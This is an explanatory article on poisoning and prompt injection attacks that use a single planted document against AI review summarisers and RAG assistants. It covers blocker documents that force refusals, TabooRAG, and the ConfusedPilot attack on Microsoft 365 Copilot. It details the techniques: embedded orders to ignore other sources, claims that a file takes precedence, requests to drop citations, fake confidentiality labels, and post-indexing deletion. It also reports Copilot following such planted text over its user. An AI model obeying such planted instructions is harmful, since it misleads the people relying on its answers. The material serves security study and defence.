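# How a single injected document can alter AI summaries of product reviews and internal documents

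## How an assistant summarises many documents, and how an outsider's document gets in

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Online shops use language models to condense a product's reviews into a short paragraph, and companies use them to answer employees' questions from internal files. In both uses, the model works from documents written by many different people, and the system's operator may not have checked any of them. An injected document is one that an attacker adds in order to change what the model writes. The attacker can do this without breaking into the system, for example by posting a review as a buyer, filling in a feedback form as a customer or saving a file to a shared drive as an employee. A single injected document can make a system decline to answer, repeat a falsehood or describe a product more harshly than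 its reviews do. How easily it does so depends a good deal on how documents reach the model.

### From many documents to one text

A language model's prompt is everything it receives as input. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) divides the prompt into an instruction, such as a request to summarise reviews, and data, here the reviews themselves. The software around the model joins the reviews into one long string and puts the instruction in front. The model then writes a multi-source summary, meaning a summary of texts by several authors. In the paper's experiments, the model read 100 reviews for each product or six news articles for each event. The models the researchers could run on their own computers limited the number of reviews to 100. A popular product may have many more reviews, and a shop may select among them in ways it does not publish.

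A company's files would not fit into one prompt, so its assistant first has to pick out the relevant ones. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents relevant to a question from a collection called the knowledge base, and a language model then writes its answer from those documents. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, traces the method to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2020.

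The work begins before anyone asks a question. The program splits each file into passages of manageable length. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too, and a component named the retriever scores every passage against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

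S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, and f and g are the embedding models for questions and passages, which may be one and the same. Sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The retriever sorts the passages by score and hands over the k highest, the top-k. The program joins these to the question, adds an instruction to answer from them, and passes the whole to the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works over a firm's documents, adds a compliance check and links to its sources, according to RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*. A passage that ranks just below the top-k has no influence on the answer at all.

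The score measures similarity of subject, not truth. A sales report with invented figures will score about as well as the genuine report for the same quarter, because both cover the same subject. No later step in the basic procedure checks the passages, so *TRIS* describes RAG as trusting retrieved evidence by default.

A review summariser puts far more texts in the prompt than a company's assistant does. A hostile review may be one of a hundred, most of which describe the same product from their own authors' experience. The company's assistant is given only a handful of passages. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) and *One Shot Dominance* (2025) both retrieve five in their main experiments, and Wang's group used ten per question. If one of the passages is a hostile sales report, perhaps only one other contains the true figure, while the rest mention the product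 in passing. The smaller number of passages makes the company's assistant easier to mislead, though its knowledge base is harder for an outsider to write to.

Internal collections are harder to get into, but outsiders can still do it. Shafran and colleagues point out that these collections often hold customer feedback and network logs, which outsiders help to write. Insiders can also be attackers, and their example is a bad employee who wants to suppress answers about customer complaints. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an attacker who is an employee with no rights over colleagues' documents, but who stores a misleading file on the company drive and shares it. Where the knowledge base draws on the open web, the attacker can publish a page or edit an encyclopedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Adding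 or changing documents to make answers go wrong is known as poisoning. Unlike a trick question typed into a chatbot, a poisoned document stays in place. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that its effect can persist across queries and sessions, so the person who gets the wrong answer is usually someone other than the attacker.

### What an injected document has to do

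Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the injected document must be among the top-k results for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the document, once retrieved, must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. They test the generation condition by showing the model only the injected document, reasoning that if the model gives the attacker's answer in this test, it is more likely to do so when other passages are present.

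These conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would score very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive falsehood might differ too much from the question's wording to rank in the top-k. Zou and colleagues address this by using a separate part of the document for each condition. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical requirement that the text should look natural enough to pass for ordinary content.

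Since both conditions have to hold, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(read) × P(adopted, given that it is read)

Shafran and colleagues got their documents into the top five more than 97% of the time. If a model then adopted such a document in 60% of cases (a number chosen only for illustration), the attack would succeed about 58% of the time. Retrieval looks like the easier step when the attacker can predict the question, but much less so when the wording is unknown. When a summary takes in every review, P(read) is 1, and the difficulty is getting the model to adopt the injected review. That review competes with many others, and the attacker cannot know where in the input it will appear. Wang and colleagues found that attacks designed for the end of the input become much less effective when ordinary reviews come after them.

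Attackers have tried three kinds of content. The simplest is a false claim presented as ordinary information. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a document containing no commands leads the system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

An embedded instruction, by contrast, addresses the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated part of a document as an order instead of as material to assess, which is called prompt injection. Some authors call it indirect when the attacker writes a document that the system later processes, and direct when the attacker types into the system. *Design Patterns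 for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both. The indirect form is the relevant one for reviews and company files.

Machine-optimised strings come from a search program. It starts with arbitrary tokens (words or parts of words), tries replacements, and keeps those that bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. With white-box access (access to the model's internal parameters), the program can calculate which replacements are likely to help. With black-box access, it cannot use those parameters and, in the strictest version, has only the model's answers to work from. The resulting text need not make sense to a human reader, and its statistical oddity can make it detectable. An attack can also combine different kinds of text, as in the altered reviews of Wang and colleagues, which consist of a short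 instruction with optimised strings on either side.

The attack can likewise have three kinds of effect. The first is refusal, where the system says that it lacks the information or cannot safely reply. Shafran and colleagues call a document that causes this a blocker document. They argue that refusals attract little suspicion because language models often decline to answer, and because a refusal contains no claim that a reader could check. The second is replacement, where the attacker's statement takes the place of the summary or answer, as when one altered review among a hundred produces a summary that describes the product as useless. The third is a tilt in content or tone, where the output still reads like a fair summary but omits a complaint or favours one brand over its rivals. In the terms used by *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, refusal is an attack on availability,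 while replacement and tilt are attacks on integrity. The kind of injected content does not determine the effect. Shafran and colleagues obtained refusals with embedded instructions, with optimised strings and with ordinary-looking sentences that another model had written.

### Why one text can outweigh the rest

The following example is an illustration with invented ratings. Ninety-nine buyers rate a product at an average of 4.2 stars out of five, and a hostile hundredth buyer gives it one star. The new average is

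(99 × 4.2 + 1) / 100 = 4.168

or about 4.17. In general, one new rating r moves the average m of n existing ratings by (r − m)/(n + 1). On a scale from one to five this can never exceed 4/(n + 1), which here is 0.04 of a star. The limit holds whoever submits the rating and whatever they intend by it.

A summary that a model writes in one pass over all hundred reviews has no such limit. An ordinary dissenting review may leave little trace in the summary, but nothing in the procedure limits its influence to a hundredth of the result. The model computes each new token from the entire prompt, so any part of the prompt can alter the outcome. Reviews also vary in length. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average review was 40 tokens long and the longest was 1,357, so the longest would make up about a quarter of the text if the other ninety-nine were of average length.

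A more serious reason is that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the instruction and the reviews arrive as one sequence of tokens and the model processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token. A label marking where the reviews begin is just more text in that sequence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection does.

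*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models keep the two apart. Each test inserts a small extra request into the prompt, once in the instruction and once in the data, and compares the outputs. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. A model that only judges sentiment has no reason to write "murder". Among the cases where the telltale word appears when the request is in the instruction, the separation score is the share where the word does not appear when the request is in the data. A model that treated both positions alike would score zero. The test set contained 9,160 cases, and none of the models tested achieved high separation. Those models are now old, and developers have since worked on training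 models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. David C counts this training among the attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, which can reduce the risk but not remove it.

The missing boundary between instructions and data explains why embedded instructions work, but it explains much less about plain false claims. A RAG system is meant to take facts from documents, so a model that repeats a false figure from a retrieved file is doing what its designers intended. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave that weakness in place. A false claim does not always displace the true one, however. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues gave Copilot a false sales report with no instruction in it, the answer presented the genuine report alongside it. A system can limit each document's influence, roughly as an average does, by having the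 model read each document separately and then combining the results by a fixed rule.

### Attack success rate

Experiments in this field usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the output meets the attacker's goal. Each study defines that goal for itself. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such differences make many comparisons between published rates unsound in research on jailbreaking, where the aim is to make a model ignore its safety rules. They liken these comparisons to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. An attack that works one time in ten has a rate of 10% if each attempt counts separately, and about 65% if the attacker gets ten independent attempts and needs only one to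 work.

Studies of injected documents differ in these ways. Zou and colleagues measured how often the system gave the attacker's answer to a target question, and reported 97% on a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts. But they injected five documents per question, and Wang and colleagues attribute such high rates to injected texts making up most of what the model reads. Lu and colleagues injected one document per question and had a language model judge whether the answer made the false claim, even in different words. Their main test on the same set of questions used only 115 to 127 genuine passages from that knowledge base, so each injected document competed with few genuine ones for a place in the top-k.

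Shafran and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system answered a question before the attack and failed to answer it afterwards. A language model judges whether the system answered, and questions it didn't answer before the attack are excluded. Wang and colleagues check whether the summary contains a keyword, such as "useless", and average the result over 50 random orderings of the reviews. Their test would count a fair summary as a successful attack if it mentioned that one buyer found the product useless, and would miss a summary that left out every compliment but didn't contain the keyword.

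## One document that makes an assistant refuse to answer

Shafran and colleagues carried out the first full study of blocking an answer with a single document. In their study, an attacker tries to stop a RAG system from answering one particular question. The attacker can add and edit one "blocker" document in the knowledge base but cannot change anything else, so the genuine documents that answer the question remain. When the system retrieves five passages per question, the model usually reads the blocker alongside four genuine passages, and the attack succeeds only if the model still refuses to answer.

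### How a blocker document works

Like the documents of Zou and colleagues, a blocker has one part that gets it retrieved and another that affects the answer. The first part is a copy of the target question, which put the blocker at the top of the ranking for 82% of questions on one dataset and 50% on the other. Copying the question also limits the attack to that question. The retriever never fetched a blocker for any other question.

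The rest of the document has to cause the refusal. Shafran and colleagues tried to make the assistant refuse on one of three grounds: the documents lack the information, an answer might be harmful, or an answer would be false or misleading. In one of their three methods, they embedded an instruction to disregard the other passages and decline. In another, they asked a second model, GPT-4-Turbo, for a short text that would lead to the refusal. Most of its texts contained no command. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, for example, it wrote that the ownership was complex and often undisclosed.

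Their own method was a black-box search for an optimised string. After each change to the string, the search program asks the target system the question and checks how close the reply is in meaning to the intended refusal, so it needs many replies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, counted about 3,900 model calls per question when they ran it. An employee with access to the assistant could run this search. A customer who can only fill in a feedback form could not, but could still plant an instruction or a text written by GPT-4-Turbo.

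### How often the documents worked

The main tests covered six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The knowledge bases were Natural Questions, with over 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, with over 8.8 million web documents. Shafran and colleagues drew 100 questions from each and used two retrievers, GTR-base and Contriever. The table shows the share of Natural Questions queries blocked with Contriever when the attack was designed to make the model answer that the documents lacked the information.

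| Model | Embedded instruction | Text by GPT-4-Turbo | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2 13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

Optimised strings blocked between 28% and 73% of questions across both datasets, both retrievers and all three refusals. Embedded instructions did better in the table, but their success varied more with the refusal they specified. With an instruction to cite possible harm, success against Mistral fell from 82% to 21%, while the optimised strings reached 45%.

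These percentages exclude the many questions that the system did not answer even before the attack. Llama-3.1 with Contriever left 51 of the 100 Natural Questions unanswered before the attack, so its 67% is a share of only 49 questions. It has the highest rate for optimised strings in the table, but it also declined most often before the attack. The prompt made declining easy by telling every model to reply that it did not know the answer when the passages gave too little information. The judging was also imperfect, although the judging model agreed with a human more than 90% of the time in a manual check of over a hundred replies.

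A blocker might also work merely by pushing a useful passage out of the top five. To test this, Shafran and colleagues gave the models four genuine passages and no blocker. Llama-2 7B stopped answering 10% of the questions it had answered with five passages, while Vicuna 7B still answered all of its questions. Adding a document that contained only the question blocked up to 20% of answers on Llama-2 7B, compared with roughly 65% for a full blocker. Most of the effect therefore came from the optimised text, though smaller changes also stopped Llama-2 7B from answering some questions.

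### More passages, and the defences tried

The attack succeeded less often when the model read more genuine passages. Going from three passages to ten cut the success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2 7B. Adding more blockers did not help the attacker. With two blockers for the same question, success on Llama-2 7B dropped from 66% to 44%. Shafran and colleagues attributed this drop to having optimised each document separately, so that their effects could conflict.

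Rewording the user's question before retrieval cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. The retriever still fetched the blocker for most of the reworded questions, but the string no longer had its effect. Even without an attack, rewording caused between 5% and 14% of questions, depending on the model, to go from answered to unanswered, and a similar share to go the other way. Rewording every stored document brought the success rate below 10%, but few operators could accept an assistant that rewrites its own source files.

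Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training a model to ignore instructions in its data. On Mistral, StruQ reduced the success rate of embedded instructions from 70% to 20%, but the success rate of optimised strings rose from 35% to 50%. SecAlign reduced the rates to 0% for embedded instructions and 5% for optimised strings. The test used only 20 questions, so each one accounts for five percentage points.

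The simplest defence against the optimised strings is to filter out improbable text. This kind of filter separated the strings almost perfectly from genuine passages. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, and leave open whether someone could make blockers that contain no instructions and look normal to both people and software.

### Newer models and more natural documents

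The six models date from 2023 and 2024. Even then, blockers made for one model rarely worked on another, and on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet they blocked at most 13% of questions. Blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o stopped it from answering one question in ten. Those results suggested the problem might fade as models improved.

Li and colleagues tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The strings, optimised separately for each model, still blocked 30.4% of questions on average. That fell to 7.2% when a program screened new uploads for signs of prompt injection. On GPT-5.2, the rate before screening was between 19.5% and 25.2%. The retriever fetched the blocker for at least 89% of questions, so GPT-5.2 usually answered even when the blocker was in its context.

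Their own attack, TabooRAG, does much better with fluent prose. A language model writes a document on the question's subject that makes the requested fact look restricted, for instance by describing a court order that protects someone's identity. The document contains no command, but it makes answering look unsafe or improper, so the model that reads it refuses under its own standards. RoyChowdhury and colleagues similarly got Copilot to refuse by using a false confidentiality label. On GPT-5.2, TabooRAG blocked answers to 76.3% of questions from Natural Questions, 68.5% from MS-MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Screening uploads for prompt injection lowered its average success rate across all nine models only from 66.2% to 62.1%.

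The attacker no longer needs to question the target system. Li and colleagues refined each document on a stand-in system with about nine model calls, then used it unchanged on the target. Documents refined on Llama-3 8B, a small, older model, blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of Natural Questions queries. Li and colleagues attribute this to different developers giving their models similar safety training, which leads the models to decline for similar reasons. Shafran and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2024, when Llama-2 7B scored best among three small models at avoiding toxic output and was also the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the later results are consistent with one.

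The earlier remedies do not carry over either. The attack's success rate rose slightly as the number of passages grew from one to ten. Rewording the question lowered the rate to 43.8% on MS-MARCO but barely helped on the other two datasets. A second check on whether a refusal was justified lowered the rate on Natural Questions by less than half a percentage point, because the injected document supplies a plausible justification. A classifier trained to spot fake news did more there, lowering the rate to 53.7%, but made almost no difference on MS-MARCO. By GPT-5.2's own classification, 85% of the questions were nowhere near a sensitive topic.

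Shafran's group left open whether natural-looking blockers could be made without a second model's help. TabooRAG only partly answers that question, because it uses a second model. The distinction hardly matters to a company that runs an assistant, since anyone can now get such help.

### Blocking more than one question

A blocker that copies one question is of little use against a whole subject, and Shafran and colleagues left open whether a single document could block an entire class of questions. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) partly achieved this in *Hoist with His Own Petard*. Their document steers the model towards a plainly dangerous request, so the model refuses to answer. Because the refusal has nothing to do with the user's question, the same text can block many different questions. With white-box access to the retriever, they grouped similar questions and wrote one document per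 group. This blocked 79% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-4, but only 30% of Natural Questions. Li and colleagues tried the simpler version, with one document per question, on GPT-5.2, and it blocked less than 6% of questions on every dataset.

*UniC-RAG* (2025) describes a related method that optimises one text for each group of varied questions, with denial of service among its goals. Attackers can also use Phantom, which activates when the user's question contains a chosen word, to try to make an assistant refuse. In each case, the attacker must still get the system to retrieve the document, which becomes harder as the questions become more varied.

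Claude, a commercial model, has had something closer to a universal blocker. Its maker, Anthropic, published a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that makes the model stop, so that developers could check how their software handles a refusal. According to Frichette, anyone who could get the string into any part of the prompt could reliably force refusals. Anthropic warns in its documentation that refusals continue until the developer resets the conversation. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published account, describes someone putting the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent, which then stopped every time it fetched the page. Frichette's page is now kept only for historical purposes, so the string may no longer work this way. Anthropic can withdraw a string like this, but developers want to keep a model's general habit of declining risky requests.

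### Is a refusal better than a wrong answer?

Users can tell when an assistant refuses to answer, whereas an altered summary looks like any other and gives them no reason to check it. After a refusal, a shopper can read the reviews and an analyst can open the sales reports. They lose time but haven't been told anything false. Refusals are also easier for the operator to catch, since software can count them far more easily than it can detect that a summary has left out a complaint.

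This advantage weakens the case for one use of the attack that Shafran and colleagues suggest, in which a business owner stops bad reviews from influencing an AI summary. Their experiments covered factual questions, not summaries. If a blocker did make a review summariser decline, the bad reviews would still be on the page, and customers would have more reason to read them. The owner would benefit more from a summary that quietly left out the bad reviews.

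A false reply that the documents lack the information is harder to catch in a large collection, where the user does not know which file holds the answer. Shafran's group points out that a refusal contains no claim to check. That holds for refusals on safety grounds, but a reply that the information is missing does make a claim, and under attack the claim is false. A lawyer who asks whether a client's files mention a certain payment, and gets that reply, may well take it as a finding and move on. To discover the error, the lawyer would have to do by hand the search that the assistant was meant to replace.

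Little else would reveal the attack. The blocker affects only one question, so the assistant otherwise seems to work normally. Unanswered questions are also common without an attack, so someone used to them would hardly suspect a planted document. The undisturbed systems in the 2024 study left between 7% and 51% of questions unanswered. Safety refusals can also be arbitrary. With no blocker present, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where the series *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off a filter for sexual content.

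Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, disagree with Shafran's group and consider refusals too conspicuous. Their injected documents make the model write a fluent reply that discusses the subject and mentions conflicting sources but gives no definite answer. On Llama-2 and Mistral models, this worked for at least 79% of questions in the main tests, with outright refusals below 15%. They tested newer commercial models only on a small scale and did not test summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user who gets such a reply will probably blame gaps in the files. A program that counts refusals will record the question as answered.

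## A false sales report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A refusal wastes the reader's time, but a false answer can lead to a bad decision. RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the data security company Symmetry Systems studied how a dishonest employee could plant a false answer. Zou's group had poisoned an open-source RAG system, while this team attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, with its safeguards in place. They presented the attack, called ConfusedPilot, at the security conference DEF CON in August 2024.

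The example is an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes in her fourth-quarter report that revenue rose from the previous quarter in three regions, to $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million, and that the company will expand into a fourth. When Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales, he gets these figures with a link to Alice's report. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no say in the expansion and wants to stop it. She cannot edit Alice's report, type into Bob's chat or break into a server, but she can share her own document on the company drive.

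### The confused deputy problem

The attack is named after the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for the wrong person. Copilot searches the company's files with Bob's permissions and writes the answer that Bob reads. Eve has no right to decide what Bob sees of Alice's report, but she does decide it if a sentence in her own document makes Copilot leave the report out.

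Access controls don't stop Eve because nobody in the example violates them. She is allowed to share her document, Bob is allowed to read it, and Copilot is allowed to read whatever Bob can. These permissions determine which documents Copilot can open, but they don't limit how one document affects its use of another. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that engineers have well-studied ways to track information through operating systems and programming languages, but with a language model they can usually enforce rules only on the inputs and outputs.

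### False figures alone

Eve begins with a plain forgery. Her report covers the same quarter and regions as the real one, but it gives falling revenues of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million and announces that the company will close its operations in those regions. Total revenue is $10.5 million, compared with $50.5 million in the real report.

When Bob asks his question, Copilot describes Eve's report of falling sales and then Alice's report of rising sales, naming both authors and linking to both documents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack because Bob would suspect that one of the reports was false, and an inquiry would lead to Eve. They print one such answer but do not say how often Copilot responded this way. Zou's group did get false claims adopted without any embedded instruction, but they injected five documents per question, while Eve had one report against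 one genuine report.

The printed answer has some oddities that the paper does not discuss. It attributes to Eve both the $11.1 million in sales for the north, which comes from Alice's report, and the 65% fall that Eve claimed. The links are also swapped, so the passage about falling sales links to Alice's report. These may be mistakes made in preparing the paper. If Copilot did write the answer this way, it mixed the two reports together, and Bob would have found it harder to tell which author claimed what.

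### A claim to override other documents

Eve then adds a sentence claiming that her report takes precedence over every other document and that Copilot should use no other source. Bob now reads that sales are falling and that the company plans to close its operations. The answer links only to Eve's report and no longer mentions Alice's. The added sentence worked whether it was at the beginning, middle or end of the document. The team also lists versions claiming that the report has the only correct data or the most recent data.

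According to the team, the retriever still fetches Alice's report and passes it to the model, but the model leaves her account of rising sales out of its answer. The added sentence makes the model more likely to adopt Eve's report once that report is in its input. The researchers could not inspect Copilot's internal steps, so they based this explanation on how RAG systems generally work.

The attack takes much less effort than optimising blocker documents, as Shafran's group did, because Eve needs no search program or second model. Her sentence also refers to the document rather than to a particular question, so it can affect the answer to any question for which Copilot retrieves her report.

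Many honest documents contain similar claims. A corrected sales report may include a notice that it replaces an earlier version, and an assistant that ignored such notices would keep quoting withdrawn figures. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give a related example, in which a user asks for a summary of last season's sales that follows a tutorial stored in the company's files. A model that disregarded every instruction in retrieved documents could not follow the tutorial. Eve's claim is illegitimate because she has no authority to overrule Alice, and the model cannot learn that from the wording of her report.

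### Hiding where the answer came from

The link to Eve's report could still expose her, because Bob can check the author before he acts. In the next version, she also asks Copilot not to cite the document, giving privacy as the reason. Copilot then repeats the false claims without citing a source. Bob can either accept the answer or reject every answer that lacks a citation, which would leave him unable to use Copilot on this subject.

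RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that readers may take an unsourced answer for the model's own knowledge and trust it more. Readers seem less likely to do so with a company's internal sales figures, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training. An operator could also use software to withhold any answer about company files that has no link, since a missing link is much easier to detect than a false figure.

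A false confidentiality label makes Copilot refuse to answer, citing security policy. Copilot withheld Alice's report as well as the document with the label. The researchers think the model applied the label to everything it had retrieved. In the printed example, Eve's report also contains the two earlier claims, so that example alone does not isolate the label's effect. However, the team's timing tests produced refusals without the precedence attack coming first.

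Eve can also delete her report after Copilot has indexed it. Copilot's search index lags behind the drive, so Copilot can still use a deleted report for a while. In the printed example, the text of the answer cites a report by Alice for the fall in sales, but the link carries Eve's name and leads to an error page. The answer leaves out Alice's account of rising sales, even though Eve's report in this example contains no claim of precedence. The paper does not explain why this result differs from the failed attempt.

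Copilot went on using the false report for only about 42 seconds after its deletion, or about 74 seconds if Eve removed the figures but kept the file. Bob would have to ask his question within roughly a minute to get the false figures. Claude Mandy's November 2024 summary of the work by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, written for Symmetry Systems, lists persistence after removal among the key findings but omits how brief it was. The same lag can expose secrets, since the contents of a genuine confidential document remained available through Copilot for about 164 seconds after the team deleted it.

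### False answers saved as new documents

A false answer lasts much longer if someone saves it. Suppose Bob, an executive, copies Copilot's answer into a memo and stores it on the shared drive. The false claims are now in a second document, under his name. Eve then deletes her report to avoid being caught. When another employee asks about jacket sales, Copilot retrieves Bob's memo and links to it, so the link leads to Bob, who acted in good faith. If that employee then writes a plan based on the answer, Copilot can retrieve the plan too. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack.

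The researchers give less evidence for the spread of the false claims than for its separate steps. They describe a controlled experiment with three users in a shared workspace and report that the deleted-file attack worked after the precedence attack, but they do not count how many documents or people the false claims reached. Copilot could also contribute only so much to the spread, because once the team had deleted a whole file, it would not generate a new document from that file, even during the short period when it still used the file in its answers.

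Bob's memo would probably lack Eve's claim of precedence, because he would copy Copilot's answer, not her report. A later answer might then show his memo alongside Alice's report, as in the failed attempt. But the conflict would now be between an executive and a regional manager, and many readers would believe the executive. Cleanup would also be harder, because deleting Eve's report would not change the memo. The company would have to find every document that someone had written from a false answer.

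### What the experiments measured

The team filled SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, with documents made from the texts in HotpotQA. Their procedure allowed for 500 folders of 1,000 files each. Between 100 and 500 genuine documents covered the subject under attack, and the team added malicious ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. They then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and recorded how long the answer took to change. The table shows the smallest and largest collections.

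| Genuine documents on the subject | Malicious documents | Genuine report left out | Citation left out | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74 s | 213 s | 284 s |
| 100 | 10 | 84 s | 262 s | 374 s |
| 500 | 5 | 336 s | 623 s | 672 s |
| 500 | 50 | 406 s | 687 s | 712 s |

One malicious document among 100 genuine ones changed the answer in just over a minute. No other setting used a single malicious document, since even the lower ratio put five among 500. Larger collections took longer, which the team attributes to the time Copilot needs to index more files. The later attacks worked faster when the precedence attack was already in effect. In the smallest setting, the citation disappeared after 38 seconds instead of 213, and the refusal came after 57 seconds instead of 284.

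The precedence attack with five malicious documents also took longer when the attacker could open only 250 of the 500 genuine documents, at 587 seconds instead of 336. The paper doesn't explain why the attacker's access should affect an answer that Copilot prepares for Bob.

The team recorded how long successful attacks took but did not report how many attempts failed, so none of these figures is a success rate. The results show that the attack was possible on Copilot in 2024, but not how consistently it worked across questions or which wordings of the false claim worked best. The team also ran the tests in a single environment it had built, whereas a real company may have several drafts of the same report, more complicated permissions and its own security settings. The team did not test whether executives would believe the answers.

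On their project page, RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they saw the same problem in systems using Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but they give no measurements. Mandy writes that the attack affects all major RAG systems. That is plausible, since the cause is a general feature of language models, but the published tests cover only Copilot.

### Proposed remedies

The paper proposes checking retrieved documents for embedded instructions before the model reads them. One tool for this is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for signs of prompt injection. RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn that even an accurate classifier will miss some attacks and may block harmless documents.

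Their other proposal is information flow control, which sets rules for what each piece of data may influence. A rule might, for instance, let Eve's report contribute its own figures but not affect how Copilot uses Alice's. The team knew of no system that enforced such rules inside a language model while it was running. Microsoft has since developed FIDES, which applies information flow control to AI agents (systems in which a model also carries out actions), and presents it as research towards future defences.

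On the project page, the researchers also advise companies that already use such assistants to divide their data into segments, audit it, flag employees who may pose a risk and verify what the assistant writes. They attribute the problem mainly to badly configured access controls. That explanation does not fit their own example well, because an ordinary company might grant each of the permissions in it. They also acknowledge that a perfect system of permissions is very hard to build.

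Mandy recommends limiting who can upload or change the files that an assistant reads, and using software that compares its answers over time. Such software could raise an alert if the answer about last quarter's sales changed from growth to decline overnight while the official report stayed the same. He also urges companies to buy data security posture management tools, which find and monitor sensitive data. Symmetry Systems sells such tools.

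Outside experts disagreed on how much to restrict. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told the technology news site The Stack that RAG works better with a closed collection that employees cannot freely add instructions to. A closed collection would stop Eve and suits official sales figures, but it would also exclude many of the notes and drafts that people want an assistant to search. Philip Rathle of Neo4j, which sells graph databases, recommended adding a knowledge graph, a more carefully curated store of facts and the relations between them. Someone would still have to decide whose figures to include in the graph.

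### Microsoft's response and later changes

Mandy writes that Microsoft contacted the researchers after the DEF CON presentation. Montalbano reported in *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* that the company did not immediately answer a request for comment. Montalbano credits Microsoft with coming up with practical mitigation strategies, but Mandy writes that the researchers offered them.

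*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the company's general approach and does not mention ConfusedPilot. Microsoft marks or encodes outside text to help the model tell it apart from the user's instructions, and uses Prompt Shields to catch injections. It accepts that some will still get through and tries to keep them from doing serious harm. For example, it blocks known ways of sending data out of the system and requires users to approve emails drafted by Copilot before they are sent.

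These last measures are of little help to Bob, because Copilot only gives him a false account of his company's sales. Nobody steals his data, and Copilot takes no action in his name. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. The article leaves unclear whether a false answer that leads to a bad business decision would count.

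Copilot's documentation has a similar gap. In a version from December 2025, Microsoft assures customers that an attacker who uses prompt injection can access only the data that the user can already access. This limits what Copilot can leak, but not how a false report can affect its answer, because Eve wants Bob to have access to her report. On the same page, Microsoft tells users to apply their own judgement because Copilot's responses may be inaccurate.

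By late 2025, Microsoft said that Copilot ignores instructions that it detects in retrieved documents. Until then, a company's security staff could not see such attempts, but Microsoft's security software, Defender, can now alert them and identify the SharePoint file that contained the instruction. Even if Eve asked Copilot not to cite her report, the alert could lead investigators to it. Companies can also keep Copilot's audit logs for 180 days or longer, which could help them reconstruct a false answer after someone has deleted the source.

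All of this depends on detection, and neither document gives a detection rate or reports a new test of the ConfusedPilot attacks. The classifiers look for embedded instructions, so a report with false figures but no instruction contains nothing for them to detect. Eve's claim that her document takes precedence is a borderline case because it resembles the notice on a genuine correction.

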